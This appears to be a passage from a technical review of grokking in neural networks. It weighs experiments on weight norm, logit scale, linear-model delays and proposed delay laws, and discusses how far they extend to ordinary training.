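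Truong and colleagues review several other challenges to the weight-norm explanation. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau produced grokking with regularizers that favour sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones. The weight norm often grew while these networks generalized, and depth alone could lead to grokking without any explicit regularizer. In *Grokking Tickets* (2023), Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo found that a sparse subnetwork, which they call a grokking ticket, generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. The norm alone therefore does not determine the delay, though it may still be one of several influences.

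Lyle and colleagues, in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, attribute the transition to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. A larger norm lowers this rate because the same update turns a longer weight vector by a smaller angle. They also found that deliberately raising the effective learning rate made networks learn features faster. On this view, the norm matters only through its effect on this rate, so a higher learning rate should compensate for a larger norm.

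Prieto and colleagues (2025) look at the logits instead of the weight norm. According to the summary of their account in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking* (Truong, 2026), training with cross-entropy and no regularization makes the logits grow without limit. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1. With 113 possible answers and 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct answer's logit is about 21 higher than the others, if the others are all equal. Rounding errors of this kind, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse, can set the gradient to zero and stop learning. *Grokking as Compression*, by some of the MIT group behind *Omnigrok*, also proposes a measure of a network's complexity other than the weight norm.

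### The clamp experiment

Most of this evidence comes from networks whose weight norm was free to change. In June 2026, Truong and colleagues reported an experiment that controlled the norm. They trained an MLP with 128-dimensional embeddings and 256 hidden units on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 59, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1.

The networks first trained freely. The norm peaked near step 340, during memorization, and then declined. The networks reached 90% test accuracy when the norm was about 54.6. This value, called the "usual norm" below, hardly depended on the training fraction. At a weight decay of 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalize sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

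The norm's value depends on weight decay, although its regularity makes it look like a threshold. It was about 49 at a decay of 3, 55 at 1, and 63 at 0.3. Truong and colleagues interpret it as the norm that decay brings the network towards anyway.

In the test, they let each network memorize the training data and then clamped its total weight norm at a chosen multiple of the usual value by rescaling all its weight matrices by a common factor after every step. Runs with different clamps started from the same initial weights and used the same data, with 16 random seeds for each setting. The table shows the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy.

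| Held norm ÷ usual norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every fixed weight norm tested. At 1.30 times the usual norm, a few seeds at two of the four learning rates had not generalized after 30,000 steps, but all seeds generalized in later runs with a limit of 160,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, no run at 1.30 times the usual norm had generalized by step 20,000. The group had earlier used a 20,000-step limit and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

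The time grew roughly exponentially with the held norm,

T ∝ exp(αρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual norm. A finer sweep over nine values of ρ from 0.85 to 1.25 gave α = 7.64, so each additional 10% of norm slightly more than doubled the time. Separate fits for addition mod 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave exponents between 7.1 and 7.9. The relation is an empirical fit, which Truong and colleagues did not derive from a theory. It also has limits at both ends. At ρ = 1.30, the networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts. On addition mod 31, holding the norm at 0.85 times its usual value kept networks from generalizing within the time allowed, probably because the weights were too small for an efficient solution.

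These results favour the speed claim over the other two. They also show that the norm need not fall during the plateau. Weight decay and the clamp both multiply all weight matrices by a common factor, so the clamp undoes the decay at each step. The network can still reduce its cross-entropy loss by producing larger logits at the same norm. Varma and colleagues call this efficiency, and it may explain why the network ends up with a generalizing solution even when the norm cannot shrink.

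The table also suggests that the effective learning rate is not decisive. Updates under Adam are roughly the size of the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so a network with ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.008 makes updates about five times as large, relative to its weights, as one with ρ = 0.85 and a learning rate of 0.001. Yet it took eleven times as long to generalize. Raising the learning rate eightfold did speed up generalization by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, as Lyle and colleagues would expect.

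The clamp could in principle delay generalization by interfering with every training step. Truong and colleagues report, however, that holding the norm at its usual value caused essentially no delay. Truong later tested this more directly by branching runs from the same network at step 800, after memorization. On addition mod 59, the median additional time to generalization was 1,525 steps with a lowered norm, 7,200 steps with the norm held at its step-800 value, and 24,162 steps with a norm 15% higher. All three branches used the same clamping procedure, so its effect cannot explain the differences.

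A fourth branch trained freely and needed 4,225 steps. Preventing the norm from falling after memorization made the wait 1.7 times as long. On addition mod 97, the wait was 3.4 times as long, with 6,600 steps at a constant norm and 1,950 in free training. A falling norm therefore shortens the delay considerably, but the network can generalize even if the norm doesn't fall.

### Starting with a small norm

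Truong and colleagues also started networks with smaller weights and then let them train freely. The norm moved back towards its usual value, and the networks generalized about as late as those with standard weights. Rescaling the norm once later in training, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value, also had little effect, keeping the time to generalize within about 15% of the free runs. Holding the norm between 0.90 and 1.15 times its usual value changed that time by a factor of 7.3.

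According to Truong and colleagues, Rupa's *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. Rupa multiplied the size of the features in the last hidden layer once, by 0.3 or 3, and in both cases the size returned to its earlier value without a clear change in timing.

This weakens the claim that initialization causes grokking. *Omnigrok* attributes grokking on images to enlarged initial weights, but on modular addition the weight norm soon moves from its initial value to one that depends on the loss and the weight decay. When *Omnigrok* removed the delay by training at 0.8 times the standard norm, the benefit probably came from keeping the norm low rather than from starting low.

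Initial weights can still matter where training does not erase their effect so quickly. Here the learning rate of 0.001 and the weight decay of 1 would by themselves shrink the weights by a factor of e in 1,000 steps, far fewer than the network usually needs to generalize. With weak decay, as in many of the MNIST experiments, a large initial norm can persist for most of the run. The result is not universal even on modular addition, where Mohamadi and colleagues removed the delay in their two-layer networks by making the initial weights smaller.

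Clamping the norm below its usual value does not seem to do anything that weight decay cannot. Networks with stronger decay ended up at similarly low norms and generalized about as quickly, and Truong and colleagues do not claim a separate effect there. For higher norms, they argue that no weight decay setting reaches the states where the clamp holds the network. But they compared the clamp only with decays of 1 and above, and their own unclamped runs with a decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, almost exactly 1.15 times the usual value.

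### Normalization and other tasks

The experiments so far used networks without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights before a LayerNorm barely changes the activations after it, so in networks with LayerNorm the total norm has little effect on what the network computes.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions, compared with 1–2% in the MLP. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which turns the final activations into logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding that matrix above its usual norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of two, and clamping earlier parts of the network had comparable effects.

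Without LayerNorm, the effect was much stronger than in the MLP, with a fitted exponent of about 15, twice the MLP's. The median time was 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at 1.00, 73,966 at 1.15, and 99,920 at 1.20. So the rate in the delay law depends on the architecture, even on the same task. The results also suggest that the norm affects the delay through the network's outputs, because LayerNorm removes the norm's effect on the outputs and, with it, most of the norm's effect on the delay.

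On sparse parity, the law held only partly. A fourfold change in the learning rate changed the norm at grokking by only about 3%, as on modular addition, but the norm varied with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm at a high value had the same effect as weaker weight decay. Truong and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that sparse parity has many generalizing solutions with different norms, whereas the solution to modular addition is nearly unique.

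### From the norm to the logit scale

Rescaling the weights also changes the size of the logits, so the clamp experiment alone cannot show which of the two affects the delay. Truong separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature τ before the softmax, which leaves the weight norm unchanged. The effective logit scale in the table is the average length of the divided logit vector over all input pairs, measured when the network generalizes. The results are for addition mod 59, with 12 seeds per setting.

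| Held norm ÷ usual norm | Temperature τ | Median steps to 90% test accuracy | Effective logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 3,675 | 23.9 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 12,600 | 34.3 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 9,100 | 29.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 6,825 | 26.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 4,700 | 23.1 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 3,450 | 20.9 |

A 15% higher norm made the network take 3.4 times as long to generalize. Raising the temperature at that norm undid most of the delay. Truong estimated that matching the logit scale exactly to its baseline value would remove 83% of the extra time, and 89% on addition mod 97. The time to fit the training data stayed between 175 and 250 steps on both tasks, so the higher temperature did not just speed up all training.

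The temperature needed is also plausible. The network has three weight matrices, and if it were homogeneous, a 15% larger norm would multiply its logits by about 1.15³, or 1.52. A temperature of 1.5 did restore roughly the original logit scale. Vysogorets and colleagues' equivalence between rescaled networks also requires changing the learning rate, which Truong kept constant. At a constant learning rate, larger weights change direction more slowly, which may explain part of the delay that the temperature did not remove.

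The logit scale gives a reason for the speed claim. Once the network classifies the training data correctly, larger logits push the probabilities of the correct answers closer to 1, which leaves a smaller gradient for improving the solution. For a single example, this gradient falls exponentially as the gap between the correct answer's logit and the others grows, which may be related to the exponential delay. But Adam largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the gradient, so this is not yet a derivation of the law.

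Truong then varied norm and temperature together in twelve combinations for each modulus. The logit scale alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to generalization, and adding the held norm explained only 1–2% more. This result is less decisive than the temperature test, because the logit scale at generalization is itself a result of training. The logit scale also leaves some differences in time unexplained. At the usual norm with τ = 1, generalization took 3,675 steps and the logit scale was 23.9, while a norm 5% higher gave 5,938 steps and a logit scale of 24.9.

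Another of Truong's experiments suggests that the logit scale is not the only cause. He kept the total norm constant and shifted some of it from the embeddings to the output layer. On addition mod 97, the median time fell from 1,975 to 1,150 steps, although the logit scale stayed at about 32.5. He attributes this to a change in the capacity of the embeddings. Alternatively, smaller embeddings may change faster relative to their size, which would agree with the effective theory's emphasis on slow embeddings. Neither explanation covers the whole result, because moving norm from the output layer to the embeddings also shortened the time.

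The temperature test also does not rule out lazy training as a cause. Dividing the logits by τ is the same as lowering Kumar and colleagues' output scale s, so large outputs could slow generalization by saturating the softmax, by keeping the features nearly fixed, or both.

With squared loss, the target fixes the size of the outputs, so changing the temperature barely changed the logit scale. A 15% higher norm still multiplied the time to generalize by 1.9 on addition mod 59 and by 1.7 on addition mod 97. Truong does not identify the mechanism. These networks are also a poor test of grokking because, at the usual norm, they generalized only 925 and 250 steps after fitting the training data, below Liu and colleagues' 1,000-step threshold for grokking.

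Experiments on MNIST differ in which loss makes grokking easier. Liu and colleagues obtained grokking with cross-entropy only after multiplying the initial weights by about 100 and reducing the training set to 200 images. The Goldilocks zone of norms was broader than with squared loss, and test accuracy first plateaued above chance. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) also needed a training set of only 200 images and an initialization scale of 100, and reports that the effect did not appear with more data. If cross-entropy made a large norm especially harmful on every task, we would expect grokking to be easier with cross-entropy. These results do not refute the logit-scale explanation, because enlarging the initial weights differs from holding the norm high, but they make it risky to extend that explanation beyond modular addition.

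Truong also tested the explanation on a transformer without LayerNorm. At a norm 15% above the usual value, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 reduced the median time to generalize from 16,112 to 3,462 steps. This confirms that something other than the norm can shorten the delay. However, the measured logit scale did not track these times. It was 208 in the baseline network, which generalized after 1,238 steps, and only 165 in the network that took more than ten times as long. Truong considers the measure too noisy in transformers and does not estimate how much of the norm's effect the logits account for.

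### Numerical precision at high norms

Truong also repeated two of the high-norm settings with 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. At 1.15 times the usual norm, precision made little difference, with median times of 12,160 and 12,750 steps. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks generalized after about 25,400 steps, but the 64-bit networks had not generalized by step 60,000. In the 32-bit case, rounding had made the probability of the correct answer exactly 1 on 31% of the training examples.

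Truong therefore regards the generalization at 1.25 as a numerical artifact and fits his delay law only up to 1.15. The effect is surprising because Prieto and colleagues say softmax collapse stops learning, but here the networks with rounding errors were the ones that generalized.

The result also affects the clamp experiment, which used the same architecture and training settings and fitted an exponential to the delay at up to 1.25 times the usual norm. If that experiment ran in 32-bit arithmetic, PyTorch's default, its points at 1.25 and 1.30 may contain the same artifact. Rounding might then explain both the slower growth at 1.30 and the finding that networks still generalize there. Without the artifact, the delay at 1.25 is more than twice what the exponential predicts. The delay could keep growing at higher norms, or there could be a norm above which networks never generalize. The evidence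 against such a threshold is therefore good up to about 1.15 times the usual norm but uncertain beyond that.

### Equal norms with different outcomes

Another way to test whether the norm causes the delay is to change something else while making the norm follow the same path as in a comparison run. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, using a transformer trained on 20% of the pairs in addition mod 97. They measured spectral entropy, which describes how evenly the variance of the hidden representation is spread over its directions, from 0 when one direction has all the variance to 1 when all directions have equal variance. In ten baseline runs, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 before the network generalized. The weight norm rose early and then levelled off.

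To keep the entropy from falling, they mixed each example's hidden representation with 10% of another example's during training. The mean time to generalize rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. In a control, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed its baseline path. There, 28 of 30 seeds generalized, after 22,664 steps on average, 8,304 steps later than the baseline.

The norm was the same and the delay was longer, so the norm cannot be the only influence. The conclusion that falling entropy is the main cause is less secure. Mixing representations also gives the decoder corrupted inputs, which could slow learning even if entropy played no part. Matching the norm added more than 3,000 steps to the delay from mixing alone, which would not be expected if the norm did not matter. The comparison also leaves out the two seeds that never generalized. In a separate test, the entropy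 of MLPs fell but they did not generalize, so a fall in entropy is at most necessary for generalization.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), posted in July, reports a more informative experiment that matched the norm. Howe trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on addition mod 97, using 30% of the pairs. He added a second loss to the usual cross-entropy loss to pull together the hidden representations of examples in the same group and push different groups apart. The groups contained examples with the same a + b mod 97, examples with the same a − b mod 97, or random examples.

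| Training loss | Approximate norm | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 50 | 10 of 10 |
| With groups by a + b | 105–150 | 22 of 30 |
| With groups by a − b | peak about 120 | 14 of 15 |
| With random groups | well above 50 | 0 of 20 |
| Cross-entropy alone, norm copied from the a + b runs | 105–150 | 0 of 15 |

The last row shows the norm-matched control. Howe recorded the norm at each epoch of a run with the a + b groups, then trained a network with the same initial weights and data on cross-entropy alone while rescaling its weights to the recorded norm. None of these networks generalized, although most of the runs that supplied the norms did. A network can therefore generalize with a norm two to three times the usual one if the loss encourages a useful representation.

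The failures in the control fit the speed claim, so they do not rule out an effect of the norm. The clamp experiment predicts an enormous delay at such norms. Extending its exponent of 7.5 to twice the usual norm would multiply the time by about 1,800, so a limit of 50,000 epochs cannot distinguish a very long delay from complete failure. The failures also fit the logit-scale explanation. In the control, the logits grew to about 10,000 and the networks gave their answers a probability above 99%. In the runs with the second loss, this probability stayed around 60–70% at equally large norms.

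Moderate logits were not sufficient, however, because they also occurred with random groups, and none of those runs generalized. Grouping by a − b, which does not match the task, helped nearly as many runs generalize as grouping by a + b, probably because both use the same sines and cosines of the individual numbers. Only grouping by a + b made any runs much faster, at best 2.75 times as fast as the same seed without the second loss. The norm and the logit scale can therefore determine how quickly a network leaves a memorizing solution, but whether it learns the right features also depends on what the loss rewards.

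These papers are not fully independent evidence, because Truong Xuan Khanh is the first author of four of them: the clamp experiment, the logit-scale study, the spectral-entropy study and the earlier paper on a logarithmic delay law. Three of the clamp experiment's four authors also worked on the spectral-entropy study. All are 2026 preprints about small networks, and their conclusions are sometimes hard to reconcile. The clamp study calls the norm the dominant control of the delay, while the spectral-entropy study assigns the main role to the representation.

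Howe is outside the group, although he thanks Truong for comments and for suggesting the a − b control. He also held the norm at 45, slightly below the level that his baseline networks reached after grokking. All ten networks then generalized, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times over the baseline. This supports a strong effect of the norm, but it does not replicate the clamp experiment, because the networks also trained with the a + b loss. With the same task and loss, two other ways of controlling the norm kept its median at 56 and 57 but gave speed-ups of 6.6 and 2.8 times, so the average norm did not determine how soon the networks generalized.

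## Whether features must change, and what the length of the delay shows

Networks in Howe's experiment generalized sooner when the loss rewarded features that suit the task, but learning the right features late cannot be the whole explanation for the delay, because models whose features cannot change also generalize late. This is a problem for three of the four accounts, since each requires a change that does not occur in a linear model. In the effective theory, the embeddings have to form a structure. In the circuit-efficiency account, one mechanism has to replace another in producing the training answers. In the lazy-to-rich account, the features have to leave their initial state.

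### A delay in ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that a delay can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model's output is θ · φ(x), a weighted sum of m fixed features. A teacher model of the same form, with fixed weights θ*, supplies the correct outputs. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent on the squared error over n examples, where n is smaller than m.

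The feature vectors of n examples span at most n of the m directions in weight space. We can therefore split the student's weights into a part inside this span, θ_∥, and a part at right angles to it, θ_⊥. Only θ_∥ affects the outputs on the training examples, so the gradient of the training loss never changes θ_⊥. Weight decay γ acts on it alone:

θ_⊥(t) = (1 − ηγ)^t θ_⊥(0).

The distance of θ_∥ from its final value shrinks faster, because each step multiplies it by at most 1 − ηκ/n − ηγ. Here κ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the matrix of the training examples' features. New inputs usually have a component along the directions that the training examples miss. In those directions, the random initial weights distort the student's answers until weight decay removes them.

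In Xu and colleagues' standard experiment, n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1 and γ = 0.0001. The features are normally distributed with variance 1/m, and the initial weights have variance ν² = 1. The threshold ε for both errors is 0.01. Their bounds for this case are

t_train ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε)/(2ηκ),
t_test ≥ ln[(m − n)ν²/(8mε)]/(2.02ηγ).

A standard approximation for random matrices gives κ ≈ 0.47. The training error then falls below the threshold within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above it for at least 12,000, so the gap is more than 10,000 steps. The true gap is probably about twice as long, because the 900 directions outside the span of the data contribute about 0.9 to the initial test error, and 0.9·exp(−2ηγt) reaches 0.01 only after about 22,500 steps.

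Halving the weight decay doubles the test bound and leaves the training bound unchanged. The training and test times both grow logarithmically with the size of the initialization. Xu and colleagues' measurements followed these relations. A two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained behaved similarly when the correct output was always zero.

However, the student learns less in the standard experiment than the word "generalization" suggests. The teacher's weight vector has length 1, so the mean square of its outputs is 1/m, or 0.001. A model that outputs zero for every input would therefore have an error of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The delay is thus the time it takes to erase the random initial weights, and the student can get below the threshold without learning most of the teacher's weights. The theorem guarantees a low final error only for a much larger sample, on the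 order of 1/ε² = 10,000 examples when the features and teacher are about this size.

### A delay without weight decay

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, had earlier solved a linear model that groks without weight decay. It has fewer input dimensions than training examples, so the training data completely determine the teacher's weights. Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and let D be the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights. For normally distributed inputs, the test loss is |D|² and the training loss is DᵀΣD, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs.

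In a finite sample, the inputs vary less in some directions than in others. An error in D along such a low-variance direction adds little to the training loss but counts fully in the test loss, and gradient descent corrects it slowly. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is about (1 − √r)², so late in training the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)², and both shrink at the same rate.

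Levi and colleagues count an output as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Accuracy then reaches 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. For very small ε, the gap between the two accuracies approaches

Δt = ln[1/(1 − √r)]/[2η(1 − √r)²].

With η = 0.01, this is about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 steps for r = 0.9. It grows without bound as r approaches 1. The limiting value does not depend on the tolerance, but the gap at an ordinary tolerance does. The following figures for r = 0.9 come from solving Levi and colleagues' loss formulas numerically.

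| Tolerance ε | Steps to 95% training accuracy | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 130 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 |
| 0.00001 | 17,700 | 55,800 | 38,100 |

All three rows describe the same training run. Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise in accuracy is an artifact of the accuracy measure and does not mark a change from memorization to understanding.

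A shrinking norm cannot explain this delay either. The student's initial weights come from the same distribution as the teacher's, so the norm is on average the same at the beginning and end of training. Enlarging the initial weights by a factor α lengthens the gap because it multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect as making the tolerance that many times stricter (about 50 times for α = 10). If r is above 1, some eigenvalues of Σ are zero, so without weight decay the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/r of its initial value. This is why ridge regression with more features than examples needs weight decay.

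### Classification and Gaussian processes

Delays also occur in linear classifiers. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai study logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy loss. In their setup, every example has the same label and the d input features are pure noise. A model that generalizes ignores the inputs and answers from its bias b, a constant added to the output. But the model can also fit the training set with a weight vector S if all N training points lie on the same side of the origin along some direction. For large samples, such a direction almost surely exists when d/N is above 1/2 and almost surely does not when d/N is below 1/2.

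Just below 1/2, the points can almost be separated in this way. If the noise is strong, S quickly grows large, and the model fits nearly all the training examples while doing badly on new ones. The bias grows only logarithmically with time, but without limit, so it eventually outweighs S and test accuracy approaches 100%. In a simplified version with two training points, the ratio between the two times is exp(½ ln²(1 − 2d/N)), up to a constant factor. This expression is about 14 at d/N = 0.45 and 2,100 at 0.49. Training uses no weight decay, and the weight norm (including the bias) grows without limit while the model learns to generalize.

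Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had to arrange the delay in a linear model more deliberately. They trained the model on two examples, each with a useful input x and three misleading ones, x², x³ and sin(100x). The initial weights were 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Validation accuracy was far below training accuracy between about epochs 20 and 1,000. By epoch 2,000 the two were similar, though not always at 100%. The delay disappeared when they trained the model without weight decay.

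Miller and colleagues also found late generalization in Gaussian processes, including on a sparse parity task. A Gaussian process predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. This result is weaker evidence against the need for feature change, because training adjusted the settings of the kernel that measures similarity, which allows the features to change in a limited way. As in their linear model, the delay occurred only with a penalty on complexity.

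### Whether these delays are the same phenomenon

It is plausible that ridge regression shows a different phenomenon that only produces similar accuracy curves. Doubling the sample from 100 to 200 examples lowers the bound on its test time by only about 5%, whereas Power and colleagues' networks took several times as long with a slightly smaller training fraction. This explanation is less plausible for the other two linear models, because their delays grow without limit near a critical amount of data. Beck and colleagues compare this to the critical training fraction on arithmetic tasks and conjecture that grokking generally occurs near such critical points.

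The shape of the plateau also does not show whether a model's features changed. In the logistic model, test accuracy rises from the start under gradient descent, but with Adam and d/N = 0.495 it first stays at chance, as it does for transformers trained on division.

A firmer difference is whether fixed features could learn the task at all. Mohamadi and colleagues' lower bound shows that they can't learn modular addition from a small share of the addition table, so no linear model can reproduce grokking there. Xu and colleagues mention that Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines, kernel methods that learn features without gradient descent. Grokking therefore isn't limited to neural networks, but these machines still need to learn new features. Even when generalization requires new features, learning them may not be the step that causes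 the delay.

The accuracy threshold explains some delays but not others. It accounts for the tenfold difference between the first two rows of the table above, and for the delay in Kumar and colleagues' teacher task, where grokking appeared only at some tolerances. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the test loss of ridge regression declines without a plateau, but that a plateau appears when they count outputs as right or wrong. On modular addition, however, Nanda and colleagues found that test loss also dropped only after thousands of steps, so a different accuracy threshold would not remove that delay.

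Feature change may still be one of several slow processes that can each delay generalization. The last layer of a network is a linear model whose inputs are the current representation. Even if the representation stopped changing, the last layer could therefore fit the training data long before it worked on new data, for the reasons just described.

Chou and colleagues found that on algorithmic tasks, the representation keeps improving during the plateau, but more slowly than the last layer adapts to the training examples. On the MNIST task from *Omnigrok*, they traced the delay instead to a representation that became worse early in training and a last layer that did not match it well. They attribute both problems to the unusual training setup, so MNIST with enlarged initial weights may be a poor model for the delay on arithmetic.

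Chou and colleagues regard their findings as contrary to the lazy-to-rich account. The findings do count against an abrupt switch from fixed to changing features. They do not count against the idea that slowly changing features determine how long grokking takes, and the experiments with Fourier embeddings support that idea.

### A general theorem for small weight decay

The two stages of ridge regression also occur in nonlinear models. Suppose that the weights follow

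dθ/dt = −∇F(θ) − γθ,

where F is the training loss, and that training without decay would settle at some point. A theorem from 2025 describes what happens in the limit of small γ, under mild conditions on F. First the weights move almost as they would without decay and approach a set of points where the gradient of F is zero. In an overparameterized network that can fit its data, this set usually contains many different solutions.

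Then, after a time of order 1/γ, the weights drift along this set. Decay pulls them towards the origin, and the gradient of F cancels the part of the pull that would spoil the fit. Only the part along the set remains. With s = γt as the slow time,

dθ/ds = −P(θ)θ,

where P(θ) projects onto the directions in which the set extends. This is gradient descent on half the squared weight norm, restricted to the set, which mathematicians call a Riemannian gradient flow. In ridge regression, the set is flat and the drift is the slow shrinking of θ_⊥.

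The theorem describes optimization and does not determine the test error. For example, a network with two weights, f(x) = abx, trained to output 1 for x = 1, fits the data whenever ab = 1. If training reaches a = 10 and b = 0.1, weight decay then moves the weights along the curve ab = 1 towards a = b = 1, and the norm falls from 10 to about 1.4. The difference a² − b² shrinks as exp(−2γt), so the drift takes a time of order 1/γ, which matches the theorem. But the product ab hardly changes, so the predictions and the test error stay practically the same.

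Xu and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. To explain grokking, one would also have to prove that the solution reached without decay generalizes badly and that the solution with a small norm generalizes well. Their theorem proves both for ridge regression under its sample-size condition, but they point out that nobody has proved them for the change from lazy to rich training. In Lyu and colleagues' "misgrokking" experiment, the late solution was worse than the early one, so the solution with a small norm can fail to generalize well.

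The theorem also does not directly cover networks trained with cross-entropy, because their logits can keep growing and, without weight decay, their weights usually do not converge.

### The norm-separation delay law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint from March 2026, claims to predict the delay itself. If θ_mem denotes the weights at memorization and θ_post those after grokking, the law is

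T_grok − T_mem = Θ[(1/c) ln(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²)].

Θ means "up to constant factors", and c is the contraction rate per step, which the preprint takes to be ηγ for plain gradient descent and at least ηγ for AdamW. Apart from constants, this is *Omnigrok*'s formula ln(w₀/w_c)/γ with the norm after memorization as w₀.

The preprint reports 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. Modeling the delay as inversely proportional to weight decay explains 97% of its variation in the weight-decay sweep, and modeling it as inversely proportional to the learning rate explains 92% in the learning-rate sweep. The correlation between the delay and the logarithm of the norm ratio is 0.91. In ten runs on addition mod 97 with identical settings, the delay averaged 1,000 steps, while the formula with a fitted contraction rate gives an average of 1,251.

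The formula does not explain the differences among those ten runs. The correlation between predicted and observed delays, calculated from the listed values, is about 0.02. This is a weak test because the runs differ little and the recorded times are all multiples of 200 steps. Still, it suggests that the formula is mainly successful at predicting how the delay changes with the settings.

The proof rests on three assumptions that are hard to accept for these networks. It treats the network as linear in its weights, with fixed features, from memorization until generalization. The preprint's sufficient condition for this requires a width far above 2,000, whereas its transformers have a width of 128. In its defence, the preprint notes that an exponential curve fits the falling norm almost perfectly. But a smoothly falling norm does not show that the features stay fixed, and on modular addition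 the memorizing features would have to be replaced by circles.

The proof also assumes that the gradient of the training loss vanishes once the network has memorized, so that decay acts unopposed, but the measured rates contradict this. Because ηγ is 0.001, decay alone would shrink the norm by 0.1% per step and its square by 0.2%. The preprint fits a contraction of only 0.14% per step to the squared norm, which suggests that the training gradient was still opposing decay. The preprint interprets this contraction as faster than weight decay because it compares the rate for the squared norm with ηγ, the rate for the norm itself.

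Finally, the proof assumes that the validation loss stays above its final value by a fixed amount as long as the norm is above that of the generalizing solution. This is nearly the same as the threshold claim, and it implies that a network whose norm is frozen after memorization can never generalize. The later clamp experiment, which has the same first author, contradicts this, because networks generalized with the norm held 15% above its usual value. The logarithmic relation may still describe runs in which the norm is free to fall, but the proof does not show that the norm must fall for a network to generalize.

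### What the timing can decide

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Kim, 2026) derives the 1/(ηγ) time scale exactly for linear models in the late stage of training, where weight decay sets the pace. Together with Xu and colleagues' theorem, this means that a delay inversely proportional to learning rate and weight decay is not evidence that features have changed. The decay sweeps in *Omnigrok* and the 293 runs of the delay law are not evidence of this either. They count against an explanation in which decay plays no part, but they cannot distinguish a shrinking norm from slowly changing features or from the erasure of random initial weights.

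In the table, † marks predictions that appear in more than one row and so cannot be used to distinguish between those rows. Each entry holds under its theory's own assumptions, and "none" means that the setting does not appear in the formula.

| Explanation | Weight decay γ | Learning rate η | Initialization scale | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective theory | None in the embeddings' time 1/(λ₃η) † | Proportional to 1/η for the embeddings †; a faster decoder can prevent generalization | Longer for widely spread embeddings | No complete structure below a critical amount †; usually faster above it † |
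| Weight norm | Proportional to 1/γ † | Proportional to 1/η † | Logarithmic, if training does not erase the initial norm † | No generalization below a critical amount †; shorter above it † |
| Circuit efficiency | No formula for the delay; no effect on the critical amount of data | No formula | Longer if the generalizing circuit starts weak | Memorizing wins below a critical amount † |
| Lazy to rich | Proportional to 1/γ when decay drives the change †; can be finite without decay † | Proportional to 1/η † | Logarithmic for large weights †; a larger output scale also lengthens it at the same initial norm | Late generalization only at intermediate amounts |
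| Ridge regression, more features than examples | Proportional to 1/γ † | Proportional to 1/η † | Logarithmic † | Little effect when features far outnumber examples |
| Linear regression without decay, fewer inputs than examples | None † | Proportional to 1/η † | Longer, up to a limit | Grows without bound as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs |

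## Whether the explanations apply to ordinary training

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks that pass over a small training set hundreds or thousands of times. Ordinary training uses standard initial weights and far more data, and training and test performance usually improve together. All four explanations allow for this because more data helps generalization in each, so the rarity of grokking in ordinary training doesn't support any one of them over the others. The delays that researchers have reported in language models, under more realistic conditions, are more informative.

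### Why language models had shown no clear grokking

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues conjecture that grokking is easiest to observe when generalization depends heavily on learning a good representation from scratch. Language seems to be such a task, since a network has to learn an embedding for every word. Yet they had seen no clear signs of grokking in large language models and suggest two reasons. Language is complicated, so even its best representation may be much messier than the one for arithmetic. Pretraining on general text also gives the model a representation it can reuse for later tasks.

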